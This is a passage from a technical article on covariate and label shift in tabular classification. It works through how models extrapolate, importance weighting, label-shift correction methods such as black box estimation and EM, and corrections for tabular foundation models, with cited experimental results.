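where $n$ is the number of training rows. The matrix $\mathcal{I}_S$ measures how precisely the training distribution determines the parameters, and $\mathcal{I}_T$ measures how much errors in them matter on the test distribution. For a linear regression on two features with unit variance, the trace is $2+d^2$ when the test mean lies a distance $d$ from the training mean. A shift of 1 therefore raises the excess loss by half, and a shift of 2 triples it. With plenty of rows, three times a very small number is still small.

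Even a shift along an irrelevant feature can make a model less accurate. In the base example, the true weight on $x_2$ is 0, but a model fitted to a finite sample might estimate it as 0.1. This error barely moves the fitted boundary when $x_2$ is near 0, but moves it by half a unit at $x_2=10$.

Accuracy can also fall through no fault of the model when more of the test rows lie near the boundary. In the first section's example, the error rose from 15.9% to 22.2% with a relative regret of 0. On a real table, the model's own probabilities give a partial check. If they are correct, the expected error is the average probability of the class the model did not choose, which also rises to 22.2% in that example. An observed error well above this average points to a real failure. A match is weaker evidence that the model is sound, because its probabilities can be right on average and still miss distinctions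 that a better model would make.

In practice, failures under covariate shift have three causes, which often occur together. The model may be misspecified, so that fitting one region better means fitting another worse. The training table may have too few rows in the region where the test rows lie. Or the test rows may lie outside the support of the training data, so that the model has to extrapolate.

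### A curved boundary and a model that sees one side of it

Suppose the true rule is $x_2 > x_1^2$, with no noise, so the optimal boundary is a parabola. The training rows are spread evenly over $x_1$ from 0.3 to 1.7, with $x_2$ drawn from $N(1,1)$. Over this range the parabola is close to its tangent at $x_1=1$, and a linear model learns roughly $x_2 > 2x_1-1$. That line misclassifies only about 4% of the training rows, so an ordinary held-out test would not reveal that the learned boundary has the wrong shape.

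Now suppose every test row has $x_1=-1$, while $x_2$ still follows $N(1,1)$ and the labeling rule is unchanged. The correct threshold is then $x_2=1$, with half of the rows on each side. The line puts the threshold at −3, so it assigns almost every row to class 1 and misclassifies about 50% of the test rows. The best achievable error is zero, so relative regret is undefined and the error rate measures the failure instead.

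A tree does somewhat better. Suppose its leftmost cell covers $x_1<0.6$. The best single threshold on $x_2$ for the training rows in that cell is about 0.2, the square of their middle $x_1$ value, 0.45. The tree applies the same threshold at $x_1=-1$, where it misclassifies the 29% of rows with $x_2$ between 0.2 and 1.

A neural network could follow the parabola closely within the training range. ReLU networks, a common type, build their output from straight pieces, so they continue in a straight line beyond the last bend. If the network keeps the parabola's slope at $x_1=0.3$, its threshold at $x_1=-1$ is −0.69 and its error rate is 45%.

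It would be wrong to conclude that trees extrapolate better. If the true rule were $x_2>2x_1-1$ everywhere, the training rows would look much the same and the ranking would reverse:

| Model | Threshold at $x_1=-1$, curved rule | Error, curved rule | Error if the true rule is the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −3 | 50% | 0% |
| ReLU network, edge slope continued | −0.69 | 45% | 0% |
| Tree, leftmost cell $x_1<0.6$ | 0.2 | 29% | 14% |

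The training rows provide little evidence about which of these rules holds on the left. The experimenter knows which one does because they wrote the rule for the whole plane.

### What each model does beyond its data

A linear model's log-odds change at a constant rate in any given direction, so its confidence grows with distance from the boundary, even in regions with no training rows. In the curved example, the model assigns higher confidence to most of the test rows it misclassifies than to nearly all of the training rows.

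Boosted trees and random forests hold their prediction constant beyond the outermost split, so they are as confident far outside the training range as at its edge. This is accurate if the feature stops mattering beyond that range. For example, a tree ensemble trained on incomes up to £100,000 treats an income of £1 million like one of £100,000, which may be reasonable for loan default.

How a neural network extrapolates depends on its activation function. With ReLU units, the log-odds eventually become linear along any direction, so confidence usually grows as it does in a linear model. With units that level off, such as tanh, the log-odds level off too. Two networks with equal accuracy on the training distribution can extrapolate differently because the last bends in their log-odds are at different points.

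Tabular foundation models do not extrapolate in one fixed way. Their prediction at $x_1=-1$ averages over the processes that might have produced the labelled rows, so it depends on which shapes were common in the synthetic tables used for pretraining. Tables full of smooth curves would favour a boundary that bends back up, and tables generated by trees would favour a flat one. In pretraining without shift, the network also rarely had to predict rows far outside the labelled ones. Giving a model labelled rows from the curved example and plotting its predictions from $x_1=1.7$ to $-1.7$ would show how it extrapolates.

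### Experiments with two and four features

Bayram and Ahmed (2023) compared five classifiers on data of this kind in *A Domain-Region Based Evaluation of ML Performance Robustness to Covariate Shift*. They trained each model on 20,000 rows from a standard normal distribution, then scored it on 20,000 new rows from the same distribution and 20,000 from a normal distribution that they had moved, stretched or rotated. They avoided the translation mistake by applying the same labelling rule throughout.

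With two features they used these rules:

$$p(y=1\mid x)=\tfrac12\left[1+\tanh(\min(0,x_1)+4x_2)\right]$$

$$p(y=1\mid x)=\tfrac12\left[1+\sin(\min(0,x_1)+2x_2)\right]$$

The tanh rule has one slightly bent boundary, and the sine rule divides the plane into repeating stripes. Applying six shifts to each rule gave 12 tests, and applying three shifts to four-feature versions of both rules gave six more. All models used scikit-learn's default settings, and none was a neural network.

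The table shows the accuracy lost in five of the 18 tests, as a percentage of the original accuracy. The support vector machine (SVM) draws a smooth boundary with a wide margin, naive Bayes fits a normal distribution to each feature within each class, and nearest neighbours predicts the most common class among the closest training rows.

| Test | SVM | Logistic regression | Random forest | Naive Bayes | Nearest neighbours |
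|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, $x_1$ moved by 3 | 1.3 | 8.7 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Two features, spread of $x_1$ doubled | 12.6 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Two features, moved, stretched and rotated (sine rule) | 26.3 | 35.1 | 2.1 | 35.7 | 26.6 |
| Four features, moved (tanh rule) | 1.9 | 0.2 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Four features, moved, stretched and rotated (sine rule) | 29.0 | 0.9 | 28.9 | 0.9 | 26.1 |

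Random forests, which average many trees grown on random samples of the rows, were the most robust in two dimensions. Their accuracy and F1 score (a balance of precision and recall) fell by 0.1% to 2.08%. Bayram and Ahmed attribute this to the averaging, but the design of the rules probably matters more. When $x_1$ is positive, the term $\min(0,x_1)$ is 0, so both rules ignore $x_1$. Moving $x_1$ by 3 makes it positive in almost all test rows. Trees hold their predictions constant as $x_1$ increases beyond the training range, which is exactly how the rules behave there.

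The same geometry explains why logistic regression fails. The tanh rule's boundary slopes for negative $x_1$ and is flat for positive $x_1$. The straight line that best fits it by least squares is $x_2=0.1-0.125x_1$. If each row is labelled with its more probable class, this line misclassifies about 2.4% of rows before the move and 10.8% after it, a relative accuracy loss of 8.6%. Bayram and Ahmed measured 8.7%. The model failed because it was misspecified. The overfitting they suggest is implausible for a model with three parameters and 20,000 rows.

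The assumption about the labels follows from the reported scores. Random forests reached at least 99.98% accuracy before several of the shifts, but no classifier could have exceeded about 93% if the labels had been random draws from the tanh probabilities. The labels must therefore have been noiseless, so none of the accuracy losses come from harder rows.

It is also unclear which rule was used with which shift. Before any shift, a model's accuracy should depend only on the rule. The published settings alternate the two rules from test to test, so accuracy should alternate too, but logistic regression scores about 98% in each of the first six tests and 82% in each of the last six. Most likely, the first six all used the tanh rule and the last six the sine rule. If so, the milder shifts mostly had the easier rule, and the finding that combined shifts do the most damage in two dimensions is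 partly due to the harder rule.

With four features, random forests lost their advantage. Under the tanh rule, the boundary is nearly a flat surface running diagonally to the axes, which logistic regression fits well but trees must approximate with many small steps. The abstract reports losses above 25% in most higher-dimensional cases, but accuracy fell by that much in only three of the 30 combinations of model and test. The claim holds only for the Matthews correlation coefficient under the sine rule, which fell by more than 25% in 14 of 15 combinations. Under that rule, logistic regression and naive Bayes were only about 50% accurate before the shift, so their tiny losses of accuracy don't show robustness.

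Bayram and Ahmed also divided the plane by the density ratio and measured accuracy in each part on 10,000 rows. In the hardest two-feature test, the SVM classified 98.7% of rows correctly where training data were denser than test data, and 70.9% where they were sparser. Reporting accuracy by density ratio shows whether a model fails where training rows are scarce.

### Importance weighting

If a misspecified model is accurate in the wrong place, one remedy is to make the training rows that resemble test rows count for more. The method follows from rewriting the average test loss. For a loss $\ell$ and a fixed labelling rule,

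$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[\ell]=\int p_{\text{test}}(x)\,\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid x]\,dx=\int p_{\text{train}}(x)\,\frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}\,\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid x]\,dx=\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w(x)\,\ell]$$

where $w(x)=p_{\text{test}}(x)/p_{\text{train}}(x)$ is the density ratio. Multiplying each training row's loss by $w$ therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the test loss without any test labels. In practice someone has to estimate the ratio, often by training a second classifier to distinguish training rows from test rows and using its odds.

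Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed when weighting helps. In large samples, the density ratio is the best weight for a misspecified model, and equal weights are best for a well-specified one. In moderate samples, the best weights lie between these two, and the paper gives a criterion for choosing them.

The parabola shows how weighting helps. Suppose 95% of the training rows lie on the right, with $x_1$ between 0.3 and 1.7, and 5% lie on the left, between −1.7 and −0.3, while the test distribution reverses these shares. The line $x_2=2x_1-1$ misclassifies about 6% of the training rows but 51% of the test rows. For its mirror image, $x_2=-2x_1-1$, these error rates are reversed. Weighting gives each left-hand row a weight of 19 and each right-hand row a weight of about 0.05, so the mirror image has the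 lower weighted training error. A tree or a network could represent both halves of the parabola and wouldn't have to choose between them, but it would have to learn the left half from few rows.

### What weighting costs

Unequal weights reduce the effective sample size, which is $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$. Density-ratio weights average 1 over the training distribution, so for a large sample the effective size is about $1/\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w^2]$ times the actual size. In the parabola example this fraction is 5.5%, so 10,000 rows carry about as much information as 554 equally weighted ones.

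For two normal distributions with unit variance and means a distance $d$ apart, measure $x$ along the line between the means. The ratio is then $w(x)=\exp(dx-d^2/2)$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w^2]=e^{-d^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[e^{2dx}]=e^{-d^2}e^{2d^2}=e^{d^2}$$

The effective share is $e^{-d^2}$, or 37% at $d=1$ and 1.8% at $d=2$. At $d=3$, the distance in Bayram and Ahmed's simplest test, their 20,000 training rows would have an effective sample size between two and three. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) derives the general result that the effective share falls exponentially with the Rényi divergence of order 2 between the two distributions.

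A well-specified model pays this price and gets nothing for it. The formulas of Ge and colleagues allow a direct comparison for the earlier regression on two features. The last two columns show the excess test loss in large samples, as a multiple of its value without shift:

| Distance $d$ | Effective share | Unweighted fit | Weighted fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 37% | 1.5 | 4.8 |
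| 2 | 1.8% | 3 | 120 |

Whether to weight therefore depends on whether the model is misspecified. Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are so expressive that the well-specified case is increasingly the relevant one. Their main theorem, however, assumes that the training loss has a single minimum, an assumption that large networks don't satisfy. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) also objects that even high-capacity models can be misspecified, a case that earlier research mostly left out. For example, a boosted ensemble limited to shallow trees can't represent every interaction between features.

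A common compromise is to raise each weight to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. For the normal distributions above, this is equivalent to weighting toward a distribution whose mean has moved only $\lambda d$, and the effective share becomes $e^{-\lambda^2d^2}$. At $d=2$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the share rises from 1.8% to 37%, but the model now fits a population halfway between the training and test rows.

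Shifts in irrelevant features make weighting discard more information, since the squared distances add up across independent features. If the mean of $x_2$ moves by 2 in the base example, reweighting is unnecessary under the labelling rule, yet weighting on both columns discards 98% of the information. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this effect in a model with features between 0 and 1. A shift of strength $\tau$ in an irrelevant feature multiplies the excess loss from weighting by $1+\tau^2/3$, so ten such features with $\tau=0.9$ multiply it by about 11. The proposed remedy is to learn a few combinations of features that predict the class and compute the density ratio on those alone. This works only if the combinations keep everything that matters for the class.

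Weighting can't correct for a lack of overlap. When every training row lies on the right of the parabola and every test row on the left, all the weights are zero. Partial overlap is harder to detect. If half of the test rows lie on the right, distributed as in training, and the other half lie on the left, every training row gets a weight of 0.5. Because the weights are equal, the effective share is 100%, even though no training rows resemble the test rows on the left. The weights average 0.5 instead of 1, which is a warning sign, but software that rescales them to average 1 removes it. Where overlap is missing, the options are to collect labels there, decline to predict, or assume how the rule continues.

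### Why weights can lose their effect in large networks

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found another limit. Weights changed a deep network's predictions early in training, but the effect faded with further training if the network could separate the classes in the training data. An L2 penalty, which keeps the network's parameters small, and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, each restored part of the effect. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not.

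The form of the log-loss suggests why. Call the log-odds in favour of a row's correct class its margin, $m$. Once $m$ is large, the loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and a weight $w$ changes it to

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\log w)}$$

A weight of 19 thus has the same effect as a margin smaller by 2.9. If the network can separate all the rows, training keeps increasing every margin, so a fixed difference of 2.9 has less and less effect on the boundary. An L2 penalty stops the margins from growing, so the importance weights keep some influence. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account in terms of margins and the solutions that gradient descent favours. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) lists alternatives, including methods that learn the weights during training and importance tempering, which is designed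 to improve the boundaries of networks with more parameters than they need.

Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the experiment on two moons, with class weights of 10:1, 1:1 and 1:10 in place of density ratios. After 10,000 passes through the data, the boundary of a logistic regression still depended on the weights, because no straight line can separate the moons and the weights affect which points it misclassifies. A network with 64 hidden units separated the moons completely with all three weightings. But when Vo removed most of one class from the training rows, weighting improved both the network and the logistic regression. Many boundaries can separate the same training rows, and the weights can still affect which one the network reaches in a finite time.

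Vo tested covariate shift on photographs, grouping cats with dogs and cars with trucks and changing the proportions within each group. Weighted and unweighted networks both reached about 50% accuracy, as did a control trained without any shift. None of the networks had learned the task, so the result is not evidence for or against weighting.

Noisy tables are less prone to this fading than photographs. In the base example, 15.9% of rows lie on the wrong side of the optimal boundary, and a network that stops training early or is trained with a regularization penalty won't separate the classes perfectly. Tabular foundation models raise a different difficulty because the user doesn't train them and so has no loss to weight. The closest equivalent is to choose or resample the labelled rows given to the model.

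### Weighting on real tables

Recent tests on tabular data found small and inconsistent gains from ordinary density-ratio weights. Jiao and colleagues created covariate shifts by biased sampling and averaged ten runs per method. With the same learned features, ordinary weights raised accuracy from 63.0% to 66.0% on a blood donor dataset and made no difference on datasets about breast cancer and surgical survival. On two-moons data embedded in a higher-dimensional space, they lowered accuracy from 84.8% to 81.6%. Weights computed on the learned features scored highest on all four datasets, reaching 91.1% on the two-moons data. The three real datasets are small, and the experiments used weights raised to a power chosen separately for each dataset, so the results are better evidence that computing weights on learned features helps than of exactly how much it helps.

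*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested importance weighting on industrial tables with a small neural network. Weighting raised accuracy from 64.8% to 66.0% on gas-sensor data and from 90.8% to 91.0% on data about truck components. After synthetic rows from the paper's own generator were added, the same kind of weighting lowered gas-sensor accuracy from 68.0% to 62.4%. The paper assumes that the labelling rule stayed fixed, which is doubtful for gas sensors. An ageing sensor gives a different reading for the same gas, so the rule that links readings to gases changes, and weighting the old rows by their features cannot correct that.

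## Label shift: how a change in class frequency moves the boundary

Under label shift, the distribution of features within each class stays the same, but the optimal boundary moves because one class has become more common. Bayes' rule gives the size of the move, and a model with accurate probabilities can be adjusted without retraining.

### The size of the move

Let $\pi$ be the share of class 1 in the training distribution and $\pi'$ its share in the test distribution. Bayes' rule splits the training log-odds into two terms:

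$$\log\frac{p(y=1\mid x)}{p(y=0\mid x)}=\log\frac{p(x\mid y=1)}{p(x\mid y=0)}+\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Label shift leaves the first term alone. The log-odds therefore change by the same constant at every point:

$$\Delta=\log\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'}-\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Suppose class 1 falls from 50% to 10% of the rows in the base example. Then $\Delta=\log(1/9)=-2.20$, the log-odds become $2x_1-2.20$, and the boundary stays vertical but moves from $x_1=0$ to $x_1=1.10$. The boundary also moves parallel to itself for any two normal classes that share a covariance matrix, because their log-odds are linear in the features and label shift only adds a constant. With unit variance in every direction, the distance moved is $|\Delta|$ divided by the distance between the centres. If the centres were four units apart instead of two, the boundary would move by only 0.55.

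More generally, the boundary moves to a different contour of the old probabilities, in this case the line where class 1 used to have a probability of 90%. If the contours are curved, the boundary can change size or disappear. Suppose both classes centre on the origin, with variance 1 in each direction for class 1 and variance 4 for class 0. With balanced classes, the optimal rule predicts class 1 inside a circle of radius 1.92. When class 1's share falls to 25%, the radius falls to 0.88. At 20% the circle shrinks to a point, and below that the optimal rule never predicts class 1.

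### What happens to a classifier that stays the same

The table shows the base example as class 1 falls from 50% to 10%. The old rule has its boundary at 0 and the new one at 1.10.

| Score | Old rule, 50% | Old rule, 10% | New rule, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 15.9% | 15.9% | 7.0% |
| Recall (share of class 1 found) | 84% | 84% | 46% |
| Specificity (share of class 0 recognised) | 84% | 84% | 98% |
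| Precision (share of predicted class 1 that is correct) | 84% | 37% | 74% |
| ROC-AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The old rule's error stays at 15.9%, so the shift gap is zero, but its relative regret is 1.26. Always predicting class 0 would give a lower error of 10%. The problem is visible in the old rule's precision, since almost two thirds of the rows it assigns to class 1 now belong to class 0.

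The shift gap is zero only because the old rule errs equally often on both classes. Overall accuracy is the average of the two classes' accuracies, weighted by class frequency, so a label shift changes it whenever those accuracies differ. When a model trained at 10% is used at 50%, its error rises from 7.0% to 27.9%, a shift gap of 20.9 points, although its relative regret of 0.76 is lower than in the other direction. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, point out that a classifier's accuracy under label shift can't fall below its recall on its worst class, which is 46% for the model trained at 10%.

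The new rule achieves its lower error by missing more than half of class 1. This is optimal if both kinds of error are equally bad. A clinic that worries more about missed cases should use a lower threshold, but it still needs correct probabilities to choose it well.

### Why the ROC curve does not change

A ROC curve shows how a model's true positive rate and false positive rate vary with its decision threshold $t$. For a fixed scoring function $s(x)$, the two rates are

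$$\mathrm{TPR}(t)=\int_{s(x)>t}p(x\mid y=1)\,dx,\qquad \mathrm{FPR}(t)=\int_{s(x)>t}p(x\mid y=0)\,dx$$

Neither integral contains $p(y)$, and label shift keeps $p(x\mid y)$ fixed, so both rates stay the same at every threshold. The curve and the area under it therefore stay the same too. Lipton and colleagues prove the same result for the outputs of any fixed classifier. On a finite test set the measured curve still varies, especially if one class has few rows.

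Recall, specificity and their average, balanced accuracy, are also unaffected at a fixed threshold. Scores that mix the classes can change, including accuracy, precision, F1, the precision-recall curve and log-loss. Calibration changes too. If a model is calibrated, about 70% of the rows to which it gives a 70% probability of belonging to a class do belong to it. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) points out that even the optimal classifier for the training distribution needs a correction to stay calibrated. In the base example, the probability that a row at $x_1=0.5$ belongs to class 1 was 73% before the shift and is 23% after it.

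### Correcting the probabilities

If the new class frequencies are known, the correction takes one line. In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, described it as already well known. With training frequencies $\pi_k$ and test frequencies $\pi'_k$, the corrected probability of class $k$ is

$$p_{\text{test}}(y=k\mid x)=\frac{(\pi'_k/\pi_k)\,p(y=k\mid x)}{\sum_j(\pi'_j/\pi_j)\,p(y=j\mid x)}$$

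With two classes, this correction adds $\Delta$ to the log-odds, which is the same as changing the decision threshold. After class 1's frequency falls to 10%, the corrected classifier predicts class 1 only where the original probability exceeds 90%.

The correction requires calibrated probabilities because it adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, which must therefore be on the right scale. Suppose an overconfident model outputs $4x_1$ in the base example instead of $2x_1$. With balanced classes, it has the correct boundary and the lowest possible error, so the overconfidence can't be detected from its accuracy. The correction moves its boundary only to 0.55, and its error at the new frequencies is 8.7% instead of 7.0%. For an underconfident model with log-odds of $x_1$, the correction moves the boundary too far, to 2.20, and the error is 8.9%.

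The correction works better for some models than for others. In the example with two concentric classes, logistic regression has a straight boundary, which can't match the shrinking circle. A fully grown decision tree assigns many regions a probability of exactly 0 or 1, and the formula leaves those probabilities unchanged. A nearest-neighbour model with five neighbours can output only six different probabilities, so its boundary moves in jumps. Neural networks are often overconfident, so the correction can put their boundary in the wrong place.

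The usual remedy is to use held-out training rows to calibrate the model's probabilities before correcting for the shift. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) reports that temperature scaling, which divides all the log-odds by one number, often left a systematic bias: the average predicted probability of a class differed from its actual frequency. Adding a constant for each class removed most of this bias. With two classes, this version is the same as Platt scaling, which fits a slope and a constant to the log-odds.

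### Estimating the new frequencies without labels

Usually nobody knows the new class frequencies, because the test rows have no labels. The share of rows the classifier assigns to each class is a poor estimate of these frequencies. When class 1 falls to 10% in the base example, the old rule still assigns 22.7% of the rows to it.

Black box shift estimation, the method of Lipton and colleagues, corrects that share using the classifier's known error rates. On held-out training rows, the old rule predicts class 1 for 84.1% of class 1 and 15.9% of class 0. Label shift doesn't change these rates, so the share of predicted positives in the test data must satisfy

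$$0.227=0.841\,\pi'+0.159\,(1-\pi')$$

The solution is $\pi'=(0.227-0.159)/(0.841-0.159)=0.10$. With more classes, there is one such equation for each predicted class. Every class in the test data must occur in the training data, and the matrix of error rates must be invertible. The matrix isn't invertible if the classifier's predictions have the same distribution for two classes.

The method needs no calibrated probabilities, but a weak classifier makes the estimate noisy. With 1,000 test rows, the estimate above has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, even if the error rates are known exactly. For a classifier that predicts class 1 for 60% of class 1 and 40% of class 0, the standard error would be 7.8 points, because the denominator is only 0.2. Noise can make an estimated frequency negative, in which case Lipton and colleagues set it to zero. If a model never predicts a rare class,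 they suggest using average predicted probabilities instead of predicted classes, because the probabilities can still contain information about that class.

Lipton and colleagues retrain the classifier using the estimated ratios $\pi'_k/\pi_k$ as weights, but as the previous section explained, weights can lose their effect in large networks. Putting the ratios into the correction formula avoids retraining, but Alexandari and colleagues warn that this can lower accuracy if the probabilities are uncalibrated.

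The other main method, proposed by Saerens and colleagues, is expectation-maximisation (EM). It alternates between correcting the probabilities with the current frequency estimate and averaging them to get a new estimate:

```
q <- p                                    # p: training frequencies
repeat until q stops changing:
    r[i,k] <- prob[i,k] * q[k] / p[k]     # correct row i
    r[i,:] <- r[i,:] / sum(r[i,:])
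    q[k]   <- mean of r[:,k] over rows    # new estimate
```

In the base example, where the true share is 10%, the estimate starts at 50%, falls to 28.0% after one round and 18.6% after two, and then approaches 10%. Each round increases the likelihood of the test features. Alexandari and colleagues proved that the log-likelihood is concave, so any maximum the procedure reaches is the global one. Saerens and colleagues had earlier warned that it might stop at a local maximum.

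EM uses every predicted probability, so it is more precise than counting predicted classes but also more sensitive to calibration. Alexandari and colleagues measured the error in estimated frequency ratios on CIFAR10, a dataset of small photographs, using 8,000 test rows and their strongest simulated shift. EM's mean squared error was 0.0080 without calibration, 0.0069 with temperature scaling and 0.0002 with bias-corrected temperature scaling. For black box estimation with predicted probabilities, it was about 0.001 regardless of calibration.

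They also recommend setting `p` to the model's average predicted probabilities on held-out rows instead of the actual class frequencies. If the two differ, using the actual frequencies makes EM estimate a shift even when there is none.

Zhang and colleagues propose an alternative that needs only a weaker form of calibration. It starts from the most confident predictions, uses their class frequencies to correct the less confident rows one at a time, and then counts the predicted classes. It was more accurate than EM on two image datasets. But on noisy tables, counting predicted classes can give the wrong class frequencies. In the base example, the optimal rule assigns 6.2% of rows to class 1, although 10% of rows belong to that class.

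Saerens and colleagues tested both older methods on tabular medical datasets. They trained neural networks on 50 rows from each class and tested them on data in which one class made up 20% of the rows. The table shows average accuracy over 100 networks per dataset.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Black box estimate | EM | True frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 67.4% | 74.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
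| Breast cancer | 91.3% | 92.1% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 68.0% | 75.5% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

The gains on diabetes and liver disorders are large, but always predicting the majority class would have scored 80% on both. A calibrated model corrected with the true frequencies should do at least that well, so these networks must have been miscalibrated, which isn't surprising after training on 100 rows.

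Correcting for label shift when the class frequencies haven't changed can slightly reduce accuracy. On a 20-feature artificial dataset with balanced classes, correcting with EM lowered accuracy from 87.0% to 86.9%. Saerens and colleagues therefore recommend correcting only if a likelihood ratio test indicates that the frequencies have changed.

### When the features within a class also change

Both methods assume that $p(x\mid y)$ is fixed, and they can do serious damage if it isn't. Consider the laboratory that buys a machine reading one unit higher. Both classes move by +1 along $x_1$, and each still supplies half the rows. The old rule assigns 73.9% of the test rows to class 1. Black box estimation interprets this as a change in class frequencies:

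$$\pi'=\frac{0.739-0.159}{0.841-0.159}=0.85$$

With a large sample, the EM estimate settles at 88%. Both corrections move the boundary left, to −0.87 and −1.00, although the optimal boundary has moved right, to 1. The error rises from 26.1% without correction to 40.4% with black box estimation and 42.1% with EM.

Lipton and colleagues suggest a check that would catch this mistake. Under label shift, weighting the training rows by the estimated frequency ratios should reproduce the distribution of the test features. Here the mean of $x_1$ is 0.70 in the weighted training rows and 1 in the test rows.

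The check can't detect every mistake. In the covariate shift example from the first section, the pooled test rows follow $N((1,0),I)$. Class 1 had the same distribution in training, so both methods estimate that it makes up 100% of the test rows, when its true share is 78%. The corrected classifier predicts class 1 everywhere and has an error of 22.5%, compared with 15.9% for the old rule, which was still optimal. The weighted training rows nevertheless match the test rows perfectly, because the unlabelled data are consistent with both covariate shift and label shift.

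### Why tabular foundation models favour the majority class

A tabular foundation model takes a labelled table, called its context, as input. In pretraining without shift, the class frequencies in the context are a good guide to those in the test rows, so the model learns to use them. If 10% of the context belongs to class 1, the model assigns lower probabilities to class 1 than it would with a balanced context. This is correct as long as class 1 also makes up 10% of the test rows, but it becomes a fault when the frequencies differ.

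Other calibrated classifiers have the same bias, but their developers can reduce it during training by giving the rare class more weight in the loss. The user of a foundation model can change only the context or the output.

McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar (2026), in *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification*, compared such changes for TabPFN-2.5 on 11 binary datasets. The context had 100, 500 or 1,000 rows, with 5% to 30% from the minority class, while the test set always had 500 rows from each class. This difference in class frequency is a label shift, although McDowell and colleagues call the problem class imbalance.

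| Change | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy on the worse class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 44.6% |
| Threshold set to the minority share | 79.3% | 72.9% |
| Majority rows removed until balanced | 77.9% | 73.7% |
| Synthetic minority rows added | 69.1% | 40.7% |
| Minority rows repeated until balanced | 62.1% | 25.9% |

Setting the threshold to the minority share is the same as correcting for balanced test frequencies, so in theory it should work well for a calibrated model. Removing majority rows makes the context match the test frequencies and saves computation, but it discards data. Repeating rows gave a poor result, which McDowell and colleagues attribute to the model fitting a distribution concentrated on the repeated points.

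They report that TabPFN-2.5 is well calibrated with a balanced context and biased towards the majority class with an imbalanced one. But on a balanced test set, even a model perfectly calibrated to an imbalanced context would show the same bias. They also report that ROC-AUC fell as the context became more imbalanced. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof, which requires a fixed scoring function, because changing the context changes the function. The context in their plotted example had 25 rows, with 10% from the minority class.

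The composition of the context also matters in practice. *Data Presentation Over Architecture*, by Tanna, Solanki and colleagues, compares seven ways of choosing the context for five foundation models on credit default, where the classes are severely imbalanced.

### DistPFN

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Label Shift in Tabular In-Context Learning via Test-Time Posterior Adjustment*, proposed DistPFN, a correction for tabular foundation models that requires neither retraining nor an estimate of the test frequencies. According to an online summary of the paper, it squares each predicted probability $\hat p_k$, divides it by the class's training frequency and rescales the results to sum to 1:

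$$\tilde p_k\propto\frac{\hat p_k^{\,2}}{\pi_k}$$

Lee's slides describe rescaling each test row's probabilities "using its own predicted results", which is consistent with this formula.

With two classes, the formula doubles the model's log-odds and subtracts the training log-odds. The new boundary lies where

$$\log\frac{\hat p_1}{\hat p_0}=\frac12\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

After balanced training, the right-hand side is zero, so the boundary doesn't move, whatever the test frequencies are. If class 1 then falls to 10% in the base example, DistPFN leaves the error at 15.9%. If class 1 instead makes up 10% of the training data, DistPFN replaces the training odds of 1 to 9 with their square root, 1 to 3. This is equivalent to assuming that class 1 makes up 25% of the test data, and it moves the boundary from 1.10 to 0.55. The error falls from 27.9% to 19.3% if the test classes are balanced,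 but rises from 7.0% to 8.7% if class 1 is still at 10%.

DistPFN therefore makes a fixed adjustment partway towards equal class frequencies, without measuring the shift. It helps only if the test frequencies have moved far enough in that direction. Doubling the log-odds also makes calibrated probabilities overconfident. After balanced training, for example, a probability of 73% becomes 88%.

Lee and colleagues evaluated the method on 253 datasets from OpenML, a public repository. They kept the test rows as they were and resampled the training rows to favour rare classes, with a parameter $\beta$ that set the strength. A variant, DistPFN-T, softens one of the two factors of $\hat p_k$ by an amount that depends on how far the prediction departs from the training frequencies. The summary gives these accuracies for TabPFN-v2, where the last column averages six shift strengths:

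| Correction | No shift | Average under shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 77.5% |
| EM | 80.1% | 78.6% |
| Black box estimation | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| DistPFN | 81.8% | 78.9% |
| DistPFN-T | 81.8% | 79.2% |
| Using the true test frequencies | 81.8% | 79.6% |

At the strongest setting, DistPFN raised accuracy from 72.7% to 76.9%. On average it did no better under shift than black box estimation, so its main advantage was that it did not reduce accuracy when there was no shift. That is surprising, because the formula predicts some loss of accuracy on imbalanced data without shift. This may be partly because many of the datasets are nearly balanced. The 84.6% described as imbalanced in the summary include every dataset whose classes are not exactly equal in size.

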